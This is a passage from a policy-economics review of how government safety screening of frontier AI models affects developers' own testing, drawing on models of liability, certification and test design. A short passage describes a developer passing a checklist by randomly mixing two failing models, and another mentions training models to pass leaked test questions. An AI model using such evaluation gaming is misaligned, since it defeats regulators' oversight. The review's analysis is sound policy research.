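Real screening falls somewhere between a fresh look and a copy. Screening that uses classified knowledge of weapons is closer to a fresh look, while rerunning a public set of questions is closer to a copy. A government that wants to avoid displacement could therefore raise K or test for things that the developer cannot.

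### When rivals do the testing

In 2002 Dutch authorities stopped the sale of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reputedly after a tip from a competitor, and Sony lost $110 million in revenue. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) was prompted by such cases and models an industry in which firms can test one another's products. Each firm decides how much care to take over its own product and how much to spend on testing each rival's. A firm that proves a violation gets the rival's product off the market and can then sell its own at a higher price. The regulator can also run tests.

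If the regulator's tests are less likely to find a violation than the rivals' tests were before the regulator began, the rivals cut their testing by just enough to keep the chance of detection the same, so firms take exactly as much care as before. The rivals cut back because a test benefits them only if it exposes a violation that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the regulator's tests make that rarer.

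If there is a lot of official testing, the rivals stop testing altogether. Beyond that point, testing one firm more can make it take less care. Suppose the regulator tests firm A more. A is then more likely to lose its place in the market, which makes the market more valuable to its rivals B and C, so they take more care to stay in it. A now expects stronger competition and smaller profits if it survives, so it takes less care. Plambeck and Taylor construct examples in which this happens but do not show that it is usual.

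In this model, a firm's inspection of its own product counts as part of its care. A small amount of official testing therefore displaces only rivals' testing, not the firm's own. The firm's own testing can fall only when official testing is heavy enough to have driven the rivals out, so the model does not prove that government testing generally displaces firms' own.

Frontier developers could test one another's released models in the same way, but they would gain much less from it, because no American official could take a model off the market on a rival's evidence. Plambeck and Taylor's results still hold if the regulator only tells buyers about the violation or removes a label, as long as the rival gains something from the exposure. Frontier AI also has few firms, and Plambeck and Taylor warn that firms in such an industry might agree not to test one another.

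Their case for leaving enforcement to competitors also assumes that regulators test less efficiently. This is plausible for electronics, where checking a single computer for six restricted substances could mean testing about 3,000 materials and cost the authorities up to $200,000, while a competitor already owns the equipment and knows which suppliers cut corners. It is less plausible for testing whether an AI model helps with nuclear or biological weapons, where the government may know more than any company. Replacing the officials with private auditors would not change the result, since third-party testing has the same effects in their model.

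### A rule that makes the firm do the testing

A regulator can also require the firm to run the tests instead of running any itself. *Regulating New Product Testing* (Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck, 2024), a working draft, compares several such rules in a model fitted to the market for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. A firm begins with a rough idea of how good its new stent is and chooses how many tests to run. The cardiologists who decide which stents to use see the results. They dislike uncertainty, so a stent with more evidence behind it sells better.

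The firms in this model therefore test voluntarily, at least when they have a promising product. With no rule, a stent better than 90 per cent of the others undergoes 7.8 tests on average, and a middling one undergoes 0.3. An ideal planner who could set the number of tests for each product separately would choose 18.8 for the better stent and 13.6 for the middling one. The firms stop earlier because part of the value of better information goes to patients.

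Collard-Wexler and colleagues score each policy by the total benefit to firms and patients, as a share of what the ideal planner would achieve. That share is about 63 per cent with no rule, 93 per cent when every product must undergo at least 12 tests, and about 78 per cent with a quality screen, which admits a product only if it looks good enough after testing.

The screen does worse because it requires the most testing of the wrong products. A stent passes if its expected quality, minus a penalty for the remaining doubt, is high enough, so a promising stent can pass with few tests. In one example, the better product needs four tests and the worse one needs ten. Yet testing the better product is worth more, because more patients will receive it. Under the screen, the stent at the 90th percentile undergoes 7.8 tests, the same number as with no rule. If the same holds for AI, a pass mark would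 change testing least at a developer that expects to pass easily, even if its model will have the most users.

The minimum rule also leads some firms to give up a product rather than pay for 12 tests. Losing the weakest products does little harm and can even help, by leaving room for better ones to enter later, but a stricter rule starts to drive away good products. A regulator who ignored the loss of products and assumed firms would test only if forced would require 15 tests and achieve only about 72 per cent of the ideal.

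The regulator in this model runs no tests, so firms cannot rely on an official test in place of their own. A legal minimum also doesn't reduce testing by a firm that would have done more. If the law requires three tests and a firm wanted to run eight, it still runs eight, because its customers still pay for the evidence. The fear that developers will treat the regulatory minimum as a target is therefore borne out in this model only when the minimum is at least as high as the level they would have chosen anyway.

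The result depends on the buyers, though. Cardiologists know as much about a stent as its maker does, and their own patients bear the risk. A person harmed by a pathogen that someone made with a chatbot's help was probably never the developer's customer. Customers pay much less for evidence of safety against dangers of that kind, so a developer may do little testing of its own for a required minimum to build on.

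*Asymmetric information in the regulation of the access to markets* (Ghislandi and Kuhn, 2016) drops the assumption that buyers know as much about a product as its maker does. A drug company puts effort into developing a good product, but neither the regulator nor the patients can see the effort or the quality. If the product goes on sale without a trial, buyers pay the same price for a good product as for a bad one until they learn its quality. A compulsory trial before launch lets a good product earn its full price from the start. This strengthens the company's incentive to put in the effort, but the cost of the trial weakens it.

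The firm makes more effort under the trial if the trial exposes poor products well enough. If buyers would soon have discovered the quality anyway, the trial raises or lowers effort by less. A trial can thus reinforce a company's work without relying on fear, by helping buyers tell a careful firm from a careless one. Ghislandi and Kuhn also let the firm cheat on the trial at a cost, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions during them. If cheating costs little, buyers can no longer use the trial to tell the two firms apart. However, the effort in their model goes into making a better product, so a developer could respond to the same incentive without doing more testing.

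### A rule for one company in the supply chain

Often one company creates a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it, for instance to answer patients' questions for a clinic. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule for the second company can lead the first to do less work on safety.

In the simplest version of their model, the creator brings the product to some level of safety, at a cost that grows with the square of that level. The specialist then adds more, at a cost that grows with the square of what it adds. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. In one example, every cost and revenue parameter equals one. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no rule, the creator brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50.

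Now suppose the law forbids the specialist to sell anything with a safety level below 0.40. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule lowers its safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The creator can see that the specialist must now reach 0.40 to sell, however little safety work the creator does. So the creator does none, and the specialist does just enough to reach the minimum. The creator's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.20 because it has saved all its costs. The specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

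Only floors within a certain range do harm. A floor of 0.30 would change nothing here, because the creator would lose more in shared revenue than it saved. A floor above 0.50 cannot reduce safety unless it drives a company out of the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, a harmful floor exists for every split in which both companies receive some revenue, and that the harmful range is wider when the creator takes the larger share.

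Setting minimum safety levels for both companies can work much better. If the creator must reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, final safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this through a non-binding agreement, because once the creator had reached 0.50, the specialist would have gained by stopping short of 1.00. The law makes the specialist's promise credible, which may help to explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

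In this model, the rule covers the specialist but not the creator. Under the rule, the specialist does more safety work than before (adding 0.40 instead of 0.25), and the creator does less. Anyone who looked only at the specialist's records would miss this displacement and conclude that the rule had worked.

Two of the model's assumptions are optimistic. The first is that safety always earns revenue, which leaves out dangers that customers don't pay to avoid. The second is that the specialist can add safety but cannot remove what the creator built in. In practice, retraining can remove an AI model's safeguards. A creator whose safety work won't survive its customers' changes has less reason to do that work, with or without a rule.

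### Safety rules and the threat of a lawsuit

In the illustration, L is the developer's own loss from an accident, and the harm to everyone else may be far larger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983, a working paper published as a journal article in 1984) gives two reasons for this gap. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, and victims may not sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to its source. Suppose an escaped flaw does $1 billion of damage and the diligent developer can lose only $100 million. The weak screen in the table then adds about $7.5 million to the expected harm and saves the developer about $400,000.

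Shavell asks whether society should control such risks by lawsuits, safety rules or both. In his model, each company knows how dangerous its own activity is, while the regulator knows only how danger is distributed across companies. Under lawsuits alone, more dangerous companies take more care, but all take too little if a suit is not certain. Under a rule alone, every company takes the same care, which is too much for the safest and too little for the most dangerous.

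When companies face both a safety rule and the threat of lawsuits, each takes the greater of the care the rule requires and the care that the threat makes worthwhile. Adding a rule to lawsuits can therefore raise care but not lower it. The best rule is usually laxer than it would be without lawsuits, because lawsuits lead the more dangerous companies to take more care than the rule requires. But if companies have too few assets, or face too few suits, for any of them to exceed the rule, lawsuits add nothing and the best rule is the same as it would be without them.

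A frontier developer whose model could cause damage many times greater than the company's worth may well fall under that exception. If so, it will do only what the rule requires, even if liability law looks strict on paper.

Shavell's rule never displaces care, because his regulator orders the company to take care at its own expense. The screen in the illustration often does, because a government team finds flaws itself, which makes the company less likely ever to pay L. The European code's requirement for internal evaluations resembles Shavell's rule, but free testing by CAISI does not, so his conclusion that rules and lawsuits work well together does not automatically apply to CAISI.

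*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; later version published 1990) shows how a safety rule can make a company do more than the rule requires. In its model, a company pays for an accident only if a court decides that it was negligent, meaning that it took too little care. The company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

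If a company can closely predict how much testing a court will require, it tends to do slightly more than would be best for society, because a small extra effort lets it avoid liability. If it has almost no idea what the court will require, the same effort only slightly improves its chances in court, and it does too little. The second case fits frontier AI, where no court has yet settled how much testing is enough.

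A safety rule reduces the company's uncertainty about how much care a court will demand, because no court will accept less than the rule requires. The company therefore expects a stricter court and takes more care. The extra care helps if the company was doing too little and wastes money if it was already doing too much. As in Shavell's model, the best rule requires less than the ideal level of care, but here uncertainty about the court leads the company to make up the difference.

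Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on what the company learns from the rule. They assume that it rules out the lower standards but doesn't otherwise change the company's expectations, and that compliance is not a complete defence. A developer might instead conclude that a judge will probably accept whatever satisfied the government, which would give it a strong reason to do only the minimum. California's clause on audits could support either view.

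Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper by Kolstad and his co-authors, found a gap in its mathematics. Kolstad and his co-authors multiplied the chance of losing in court by the average cost of an accident. But a court may be more likely to find a company negligent when the accident was a bad one, so the cases that the company loses could cost more than the average. Ewerhart and Schmitz show that the original equation holds if damages equal the harm expected beforehand and the chance of an accident does not depend on the court's view. The second condition is easy to accept, but the first is harder because courts ordinarily look at the harm that actually happened.

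Money also cannot fully compensate someone for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when victims can affect their own exposure to a risk and receive only partial compensation, negligence law alone works badly, and the best policy may combine it with a safety rule. Only part of this argument applies to the worst AI accidents. Compensation would be partial because people would die, but those in danger from a pathogen could do little to protect themselves.

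### Approval, withdrawal and how long a firm keeps testing

Shavell and Kolstad treat care as a single decision, whereas developers test a model, look at the results and decide whether to go on. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model this sequence in *Regulation with Experimentation*. A firm pays for tests of a product that may be good or bad, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. At each moment the firm can abandon the product, keep testing or try to launch it. More information arrives after the launch, and enough bad news can lead to its withdrawal.

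The firm in this model doesn't test at all without regulation. It launches at once and never withdraws, because a bad product earns it as much as a good one. The stent makers behaved quite differently, and the difference depends on whether customers can recognise evidence of safety and will pay for it. If so, official tests can displace testing that the firm was already doing, but otherwise there is hardly any to displace, and the firm will do nearly all of its testing in response to the law.

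If a firm needs approval before it can launch, it has to keep testing until its evidence meets the standard. Raising a low standard makes whoever pays for the tests continue through more bad results, because approval is then worth more. Past a certain point, the tests needed to meet the standard cost too much, and whoever pays for them gives up sooner. None of the American federal schemes of 2026 requires approval, so neither effect would arise under them.

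The threat of withdrawal after launch also affects how much a firm tests before launch. Suppose a regulator will order a product off the market when the evidence against it reaches a certain level. The firm would lose a product that was still profitable, so it wants to launch with the evidence against the product well below that level. If tests are cheap, it will test for longer before launching than it would under a liability rule that led it to withdraw the product at the same point. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model could have this effect if developers believe the Commission would use it.

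Liability reduces total testing because it makes the product less valuable to the firm, which therefore abandons a doubtful product earlier instead of paying for more tests. But the public isn't harmed if a firm drops a bad product after two tests and skips the next ten. Henry and colleagues favour liability when society gains little from a good product beyond the firm's own profit, because the firm may otherwise persist with a poor one for too long. When society gains a great deal, as with a new vaccine, they would remove liability and approve products more readily, so that firms don't give up on something valuable.

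Firms also care whether an approval will last. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should promise not to reopen a merger decision, given that the best information arrives only afterwards, when undoing the decision is expensive. For an AI developer, such a promise would remove the threat of later withdrawal, and with it one reason to keep testing after approval.

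*Regulation with Experimentation* assumes that everyone sees the test results, which is its most doubtful assumption when applied to AI. The paper defends this assumption for drugs, where firms have to disclose their trial results. A frontier developer can usually keep an internal result to itself. It may run fewer tests, to avoid creating a record that could hurt it in court, or run many and show officials only the favorable results.

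## Formal models of payment, compulsion and the rewards of passing

Whether a developer gains from testing, or from hiding a bad result, depends on who pays for the screen, whether the developer can refuse it, and what it earns by passing. The example from the previous section can show the effect of changing these terms one at a time. The starting case is the ordinary developer with a free screen that catches half of the flaws the developer misses. A catch costs $20 million and an accident costs $100 million.

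| Terms of the scheme | Own testing (d) | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| Free screen | 0.30 | 0.070 |
| Free screen; government pays a quarter of own testing | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Free screen; law requires d of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Free screen; liability shield cuts L to 40 | 0.15 | 0.085 |
| Weak screen (s = 0.2); same shield | 0.18 | 0.131 |
| Free screen; same shield, but only if d reaches 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
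| Free screen; $40 million contract, lost after a catch | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Free screen; same contract, lost after a catch or an accident | 0.50 | 0.050 |

Different numbers could change the order of some rows.

### Fees and subsidies

A fixed fee for the outside test does not appear in the formula for d, because the developer pays the same fee however much of its own testing it does. Once the developer has decided to take the test, who pays for it does not affect displacement. But the fee can affect that decision. The screen saves this developer about $4.8 million in expected costs, because it sometimes replaces an accident with a cheaper official finding. If the outside test costs $6 million, the developer will refuse it without government help but accept it with a $2 million grant. Its own testing would then fall from 0.50 to 0.30, but the public would still be safer than if it had refused.

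A subsidy for the developer's own testing works differently because it makes each extra test cheaper. If the government pays a quarter of the cost of testing, c falls from 40 to 30 and d rises to 0.40. The subsidy costs the government $800,000, and the developer also spends more of its own money than before. But it is hard to define what counts as safety testing, so a developer could relabel its ordinary quality checks and collect the subsidy without finding any more flaws.

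The effect of a subsidy also depends on which company receives it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer and the firms can all pay for extra safety training. Each firm wants a certain total amount and adds whatever the developer has not supplied. Suppose that amount is 100 units. If the developer supplies 30, each firm adds 70. If the developer supplies 40, each firm adds only 60, so the total stays at 100. Safety doesn't improve until the developer supplies more than 100. A modest subsidy to the developer therefore only displaces the firms' work, while a subsidy to the firms raises the total. If the firms are doing no safety work, the government should subsidise the developer instead.

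### Voluntary and compulsory schemes

A developer in the illustration will volunteer for a free screen only if the screen lowers its total expected cost. The screen does this when a catch costs less than an accident, which is also the condition for displacement. So if taking part brings no other benefit, developers volunteer for exactly the screens that lead them to test less. When a catch costs $120 million, the developer refuses the screen because it would raise its expected costs by about $950,000, even though it would also raise d to 0.55.

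A government that wants reinforcement must therefore compel developers to take part or give them another reason to. In this example, a $1 million payment for taking part would be enough, and it would not reduce testing if the company received it whatever the result. Real companies may also volunteer to please the government or to head off a stricter law. The American testing agreements could therefore reinforce testing in principle, but the fact that companies signed them voluntarily is weak evidence that they do.

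Making the outside test compulsory does not by itself change how much a participating developer tests. A law that required the ordinary developer to test until d reached 0.50 would reduce the escape probability to 0.05. This would cost the developer $800,000 more than the amount of testing it would choose under the screen. If inspectors discover one shortfall in five, the fine must exceed $4 million to make cheating unprofitable. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Verifying d is much harder. An inspector can count the team's tests and read its reports, but the team can run many tests that were never likely to find anything.

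A single minimum for every developer also does little to raise the testing of the most diligent ones. The diligent developer from the previous section finds 80 per cent of flaws when there is no screen and 48 per cent under the free screen, so a required minimum of 50 per cent hardly changes its testing. The escape probability for its models would be 0.05, compared with 0.04 without the screen. The minimum would have to be 60 per cent to bring that probability back to 0.04.

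Tsoy's results on minimum standards are more encouraging than those of Laufer and colleagues, who found that a weak rule for one company could make the final product less safe. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what the firms already want changes nothing, and a higher one raises the total. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. Bargaining probably matters a great deal. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it can charge more for a model that saves its customers work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the creator could leave the work to the specialist and still collect its share of the revenue. Whether a weak rule does harm may therefore depend on how developers charge their business customers.

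Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the firms have similar costs, that access to AI does not let one firm drive out the others, and that the government enforces its rules perfectly. Tsoy relaxes several of these assumptions in turn. Firms still cut their own spending as the developer spends more, and the total still does not fall, when their costs differ, when safety training pays off at a different rate, or when several developers compete but customers cannot easily switch between them. If a firm has to adopt AI to survive, it still responds the same way, but the developer chooses a different level of spending. All of these extensions keep the assumption of perfect enforcement, which is especially doubtful for testing because outsiders can measure training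 data more easily than they can judge how hard a team looked for flaws.

### Liability shields and other rewards

Suppose a developer owes less for an accident if its model has gone through the screen, so that L falls from 100 to 40. Its own testing then falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the escape probability rises to 0.085. This is still better than no scheme, because the officials catch half of what the developer misses. If they catch only a fifth, the escape probability is 0.131, which is worse than the 0.10 with no scheme. Without the reduced liability, the same weak screen would give an escape probability of about 0.093, so the screen's weakness alone does not make the scheme worse than none.

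A government can avoid this by granting the shield only to developers that do enough testing of their own. In this example, a developer that must reach d of 0.50 to qualify will do so, because the protection is worth more to it than the extra tests cost. The government could require as much as 0.63 before the developer gave up the shield. The same shield leads to very little own testing when the developer can earn it by passing the official test. Requiring thorough own testing, however, again depends on someone who can verify how well the developer tests. The first draft of California's SB 813 tied its protection in court to a certificate, so the bill's effect would have depended on what the certifier examined.

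The effect of a liability shield also depends on who bears the loss that the developer escapes. In Tsoy's model, dividing existing liability between the developer and its business customers does not change safety, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. Similarly, if a shield left a hospital to pay for harm done by a developer's model, the hospital would demand a lower price or a safer model. But if the shield left the loss with an injured patient who never dealt with the developer, the developer would face no such pressure.

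A reward that the developer can lose has the opposite effect from a shield. Suppose passing brings a government contract worth $40 million in profit, which the company forfeits if officials find a flaw. Being caught now costs the company $60 million instead of $20 million, and d rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If an accident also ends the contract, d returns to 0.50 and the escape probability falls to 0.05. South Korea's preference for certified products in public purchasing could work like this, but only if a company that fails actually loses the business. A company that can repair the flaw and pass a month later loses only a month of sales.

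### Who hires the assessor

When private assessors do the screening, their incentives also matter. *Imperfect competition in certification markets* (Franzoni, 1999) models an industry in which a firm must obtain a certificate before it can operate. The firms have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause, so they comply with the safety rules only if they expect a certifier to catch violations. Outsiders cannot observe the certifier's effort, and the certifier makes an effort only because it pays a penalty if a certificate turns out to be wrong.

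In this model, there are always some firms that break the rules. If every firm complied, certifiers would have nothing to find and would stop checking, and breaking the rules would then become profitable. Suppose a thorough check costs a certifier $1 million, and certifying a non-compliant firm costs it $5 million on average, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Then one applicant in five is non-compliant. Doubling the expected penalty reduces this to one in ten.

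In equilibrium every certifier makes the same effort, so the competition in laxity that Scholl fears does not occur here. A certifier known for easy checks would attract the non-compliant firms, and would then have to check harder to avoid the penalty. But if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of a thorough check, certifiers don't check at all. An AI auditor might lose little from a wrong report if accidents are rare and hard to trace, and a small auditing firm could not pay for a large disaster. An auditor's largest penalty may be the future business it would lose if it were removed from California's register.

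Franzoni also finds that more competition or a cap on fees may not benefit society. A high fee keeps some firms from applying, both non-compliant and compliant. When the fee falls, more firms of both kinds apply, and the non-compliant share stays the same. Certifiers check more carefully, but more non-compliant firms may still get through.

A government could also pay certifiers for the failures they find. Franzoni does not consider this, but a bounty would affect the certifier's decision in the same way as the penalty. In the example, a bounty of $5 million would also reduce the non-compliant share to one in ten. But certifiers would earn less as developers became more careful, so good ones might leave. A regular payment that certifiers lose if they miss a failure they should have found would keep them in business.

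The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would assign auditors and pay them with fees from developers that opt in. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tried a similar arrangement. If assignment leads to better audits, developers in the illustration test less but safety improves. When an audit's chance of catching a flaw the developer missed rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer's own testing falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and the escape probability falls from 0.07 to 0.033.

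This developer would welcome the better auditor, because a catch costs it $80 million less than an accident. A developer for which a catch costs more than an accident would prefer the laxest auditor. Assigning auditors therefore matters most where audit findings have serious consequences, which is also where audits can reinforce developers' own testing. But because the clearinghouse would be optional, developers that prefer lax auditors could stay out of it.

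Whether the developer or its customers pay for an assessment affects what buyers learn. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compare the two arrangements in a market where the seller knows whether its product is good or bad and the buyer does not. If sellers pay, only those with good products buy certificates, so buyers can infer that an uncertified product is bad. If buyers pay, a seller of a bad product can charge the same high price as a seller of a good one, and the buyer checks only some of the time. The certifier can also earn more by setting a price that keeps buyers uncertain, because they then want more checks.

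Stahl and Strausz find that certification reveals more when sellers pay for it than when buyers do, which favours letting developers pay. But they assume that the certifier is honest and deliberately leave out bribery and capture, the main objections to letting developers hire their own auditors. They also find that buyer-paid certification may be better for society if a subsidy brings its price below cost. Government testing resembles a subsidised check on behalf of buyers, so their paper does not show that developers should take it over.

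A certifier paid by sellers may also do little testing. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a seller that has some idea of how good its product is but needs a test to know for certain. A monopoly certifier offers a choice of certificates at different prices. In the simplest example, it runs no informative test. A seller that thinks its product has a 60 per cent chance of being good pays 0.36 for its certificate, and one that puts the chance at 80 per cent pays 0.64. Buyers see how much each seller paid and adjust what they will pay for the product. The certifier takes all the proceeds, so a seller gains nothing by pretending its product is better or worse than it believes.

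The certificate in this example reveals everything the seller already knew and nothing new. In the general model, the certifier may run some informative tests, but fewer than would be best for society. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to produce new information. For AI, certifiers would need to run tests that the developer has not run. Sellers in the model get their initial knowledge free, whereas an AI developer has to pay for testing to get it. In the simplest example, no seller makes a profit, regardless of what it knows, so a developer in that position would have no reason to pay for its own tests.

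### Pass marks and checklists

Most certificates report only that a product passed. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) explains why sellers tend to choose pass-only tests and make them too easy. In the model, a seller picks a test privately and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test gave no usable answer. Buyers know that this claim is true for some sellers, so they pay a middling price when they see no result. The seller then chooses a test that lets it disclose any result that would earn more than that price and hide the rest.

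For example, suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, all values equally likely, and a quarter of tests give no usable answer. The seller chooses a pass mark of about 33. Products without a disclosed result sell for 33 and those with a pass sell for 67, so a product worth only 34 that passes sells for about twice its value. Prices would follow quality most closely with a pass mark of about 58, which is why DeMarzo and colleagues favour a minimum standard for certificates. If every test gave a usable answer, the seller's chosen mark would fall towards zero and a pass would reveal almost nothing about a product's value.

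This model treats the product's quality as fixed, so it does not show that developers stop making an effort once they expect to pass. That can happen under the conditional liability shield, where a developer that must reach 0.50 to qualify stops at exactly 0.50 because further testing costs more than it saves. Raising the threshold would increase testing until the developer decided that the shield was no longer worth the extra testing.

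A screen with several pass marks can also fail by admitting some bad models or driving out good ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a government that sees only a model's outputs can avoid both failures only if every random mixture of bad models also counts as bad. The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.

Checklists usually break this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least half of the dangerous requests about hacking and at least half of those about pathogens. One model refuses 90 per cent of the hacking requests and 30 per cent of the pathogen requests, and a second does the reverse, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 60 per cent of each kind and pass, without having improved either model. The government could set a pass mark for the average across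 both topics, but then a strong result on one topic could make up for a weak result on the other. It could also fail any result that such a mixture could produce, but it would then fail some honest developers.

Singh and colleagues also show when a fee deters bad models. A developer with a bad model will apply if its chance of passing by mistake is greater than the fee divided by what the model would earn. If the fee is $15 million and the market is worth $100 million, the fee deters bad models as long as the false pass rate is no higher than 15 per cent. If a frontier model would earn $5 billion and the fee is $5 million, the limit is 0.1 per cent. An ordinary testing fee will therefore hardly deter a frontier developer.

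One proposal is to make the value of the licence depend on the test results, so that the developer in effect bets on its own model. In one experiment, image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds. A classifier trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum licence value of 250, while one that often relied on the background did not recover its entry fee of 15. The theory assumes that the developer already knows how good its model is. A real developer would have to test its model before deciding whether to bet on it, so such a scheme could reinforce developers' own testing.

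Singh and colleagues' main result assumes that each developer acts alone and cares only about its average profit. They acknowledge that real companies may fear risk, misjudge their chances or coordinate. The scheme can still work without a full description of bad models, as long as the requirement concerns an average that officials can estimate and they have enough data. With a less exact measure, it still keeps bad models out but also deters some providers of acceptable ones. In a simulated fairness test that allowed a gap of up to 0.6, providers with a gap of 0.5 could decide not to take part.

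### Dangers the screen does not cover

Suppose the illustration has two dangers instead of one, each with the same chance of a flaw and the same cost of an accident, and one team of fixed size tests for both. With no screen, the team finds half the flaws of each kind, and on average 0.20 flaws escape. Officials then test for one danger and catch half the flaws of that kind that the team missed. The table shows the average number of flaws that escape when officials announce which danger they will test for and when they choose it secretly at random.

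| Cost of a catch | Officials announce the danger | Officials choose secretly |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.142 | 0.150 |
| $120 million | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| $300 million | 0.174 | 0.150 |

When officials announce which danger they will test for and a catch costs little, the manager leaves more of that testing to them and moves staff to the other danger. This displacement helps, because nobody else is testing for the other danger. When a catch costs $300 million, she moves staff the other way, and her team finds 63 per cent of the flaws that officials will look for but only 32 per cent of the rest. Economists call this a multitasking problem, in which rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. A count of tests for the announced danger would show reinforcement, even though the unannounced danger had become more likely to go unnoticed.

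These figures depend on the team staying the same size. If the company cut staff as soon as officials took over some of the work, and moved nobody to testing for the other danger, 0.17 flaws would escape in the cheap case instead of 0.142. Whether government screening makes the public safer may therefore depend on whether the head of testing can keep the staff whom screening frees from that work.

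### Keeping the tests secret

Keeping the choice of danger secret prevents the shift of staff, because the manager has equal reason to prepare for both dangers. Secrecy is valuable when a failure would do serious damage, but slightly harmful when the damage would be small and an announcement would have sent staff where they were needed.

Keeping the exact questions secret has a different purpose, to stop developers from training their models to pass. Suppose developers learn the questions and the test becomes worthless. If everyone understands this and a pass brings no reward, the developer goes back to finding half the flaws itself, and the escape probability is 0.10. If a pass still brings the liability shield, the developer finds only 20% of the flaws and the escape probability rises to 0.16, the worst result in any version of this section's illustration.

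Secrecy can also make developers too cautious. Suppose a safe and useful model would earn its developer $30 million if it passed and cost the developer $50 million if it failed. The developer will submit the model only if it thinks the chance of failing is below 37.5 per cent. If it can't tell what officials consider dangerous, it may put the chance at 40 per cent and shelve the model. Officials could reduce this fear by making the test easier or reducing the penalty for failing, but either change could weaken the developer's reason to prepare. They could also publish the standard a model must meet and keep the test questions secret. Overcaution should be a smaller problem under the voluntary American schemes than under a compulsory licence.

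### Lighter inspection as the reward

A government short of testers might offer a lighter inspection to developers that test well themselves. The European code's exception for a model that is as safe as one already evaluated is a bargain of this kind. Such an offer appeals to a developer only if inspection is a burden. In the illustration, an accident would cost the developer far more than a catch does, so if inspection itself cost nothing, the developer would not want a lighter one that caught less.

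But suppose that a full inspection delays the launch and costs the developer $6 million, while a light one costs it $1 million but catches only 20 per cent of the flaws the developer missed, instead of 50 per cent. If officials offer the light inspection on condition that the developer raises its own testing from 0.30 to 0.50, the developer will accept, but the escape probability will rise from 0.07 to 0.08. Officials would have to require testing of about 0.56 to keep the public as safe as before, and the developer would accept that too.

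Officials who no longer have to inspect this developer fully can examine others, which may justify a small increase in risk from the one they trust. But once inspections are lighter, the developer would rather find 42 per cent of flaws than 56 per cent. If it does this undetected, the escape probability rises to about 0.093. Officials therefore have to keep checking the developer's own testing, which takes some of the staff time they hoped to save.

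## Controlled experiments on double checks, auditors and inspections

In the preceding illustrations, the developer cuts its testing only when a manager calculates that a cut is worthwhile. But even if the manager cuts nothing, the staff who run the tests may become less careful once they know that a government team will examine the same model. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. A company's records might not reveal it, because the staff could still run every test on their list.

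Experimenters can look for such an effect by randomly assigning people to share a task or work alone. Random assignment avoids the problem that outside checks of AI tend to arrive just when the danger is growing. However, the experiments here studied students, Indian textile mills and Californian workplaces, not AI developers.

### When two people share a check

Researchers in Berlin have run several experiments in which people monitor an automated process and can cross-check whether it is working properly. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports that people who had a partner doing the same job cross-checked significantly less than people working alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The loss was smaller among people who expected the researchers to track their individual performance and tell them the results.

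In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the job of monitoring automation and expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair of them did no better than one person alone. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as well as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

If each partner finds a quarter fewer failures than a person working alone, that drop by itself would not usually cancel the benefit of having two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone finds 60 per cent of failures. Two partners who each find 45 per cent, and whose misses are unrelated, will together find about 70 per cent. The pair would do no better than one person only if people working alone found about nine failures in ten, or if partners tended to miss the same ones. Officials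 who use a developer's own methods would also tend to miss the same failures as the developer.

The feedback result suggests that officials could easily discourage loafing by giving the developer a list of every flaw they found and marking the ones its own team had missed. The head of testing could then judge her staff's work. If officials say only that the model raised no serious concern, nobody learns whether the staff were careful. A detailed report could therefore help even under the American agreements, which carry no penalty.

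### When a reliable checker goes first

In other experiments, people check one after the other. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, summarise an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which people checked the quality of chemical products, either alone or after another person had checked them. When the second checkers learned that the person before them made hardly any mistakes, they checked less and less often. They missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

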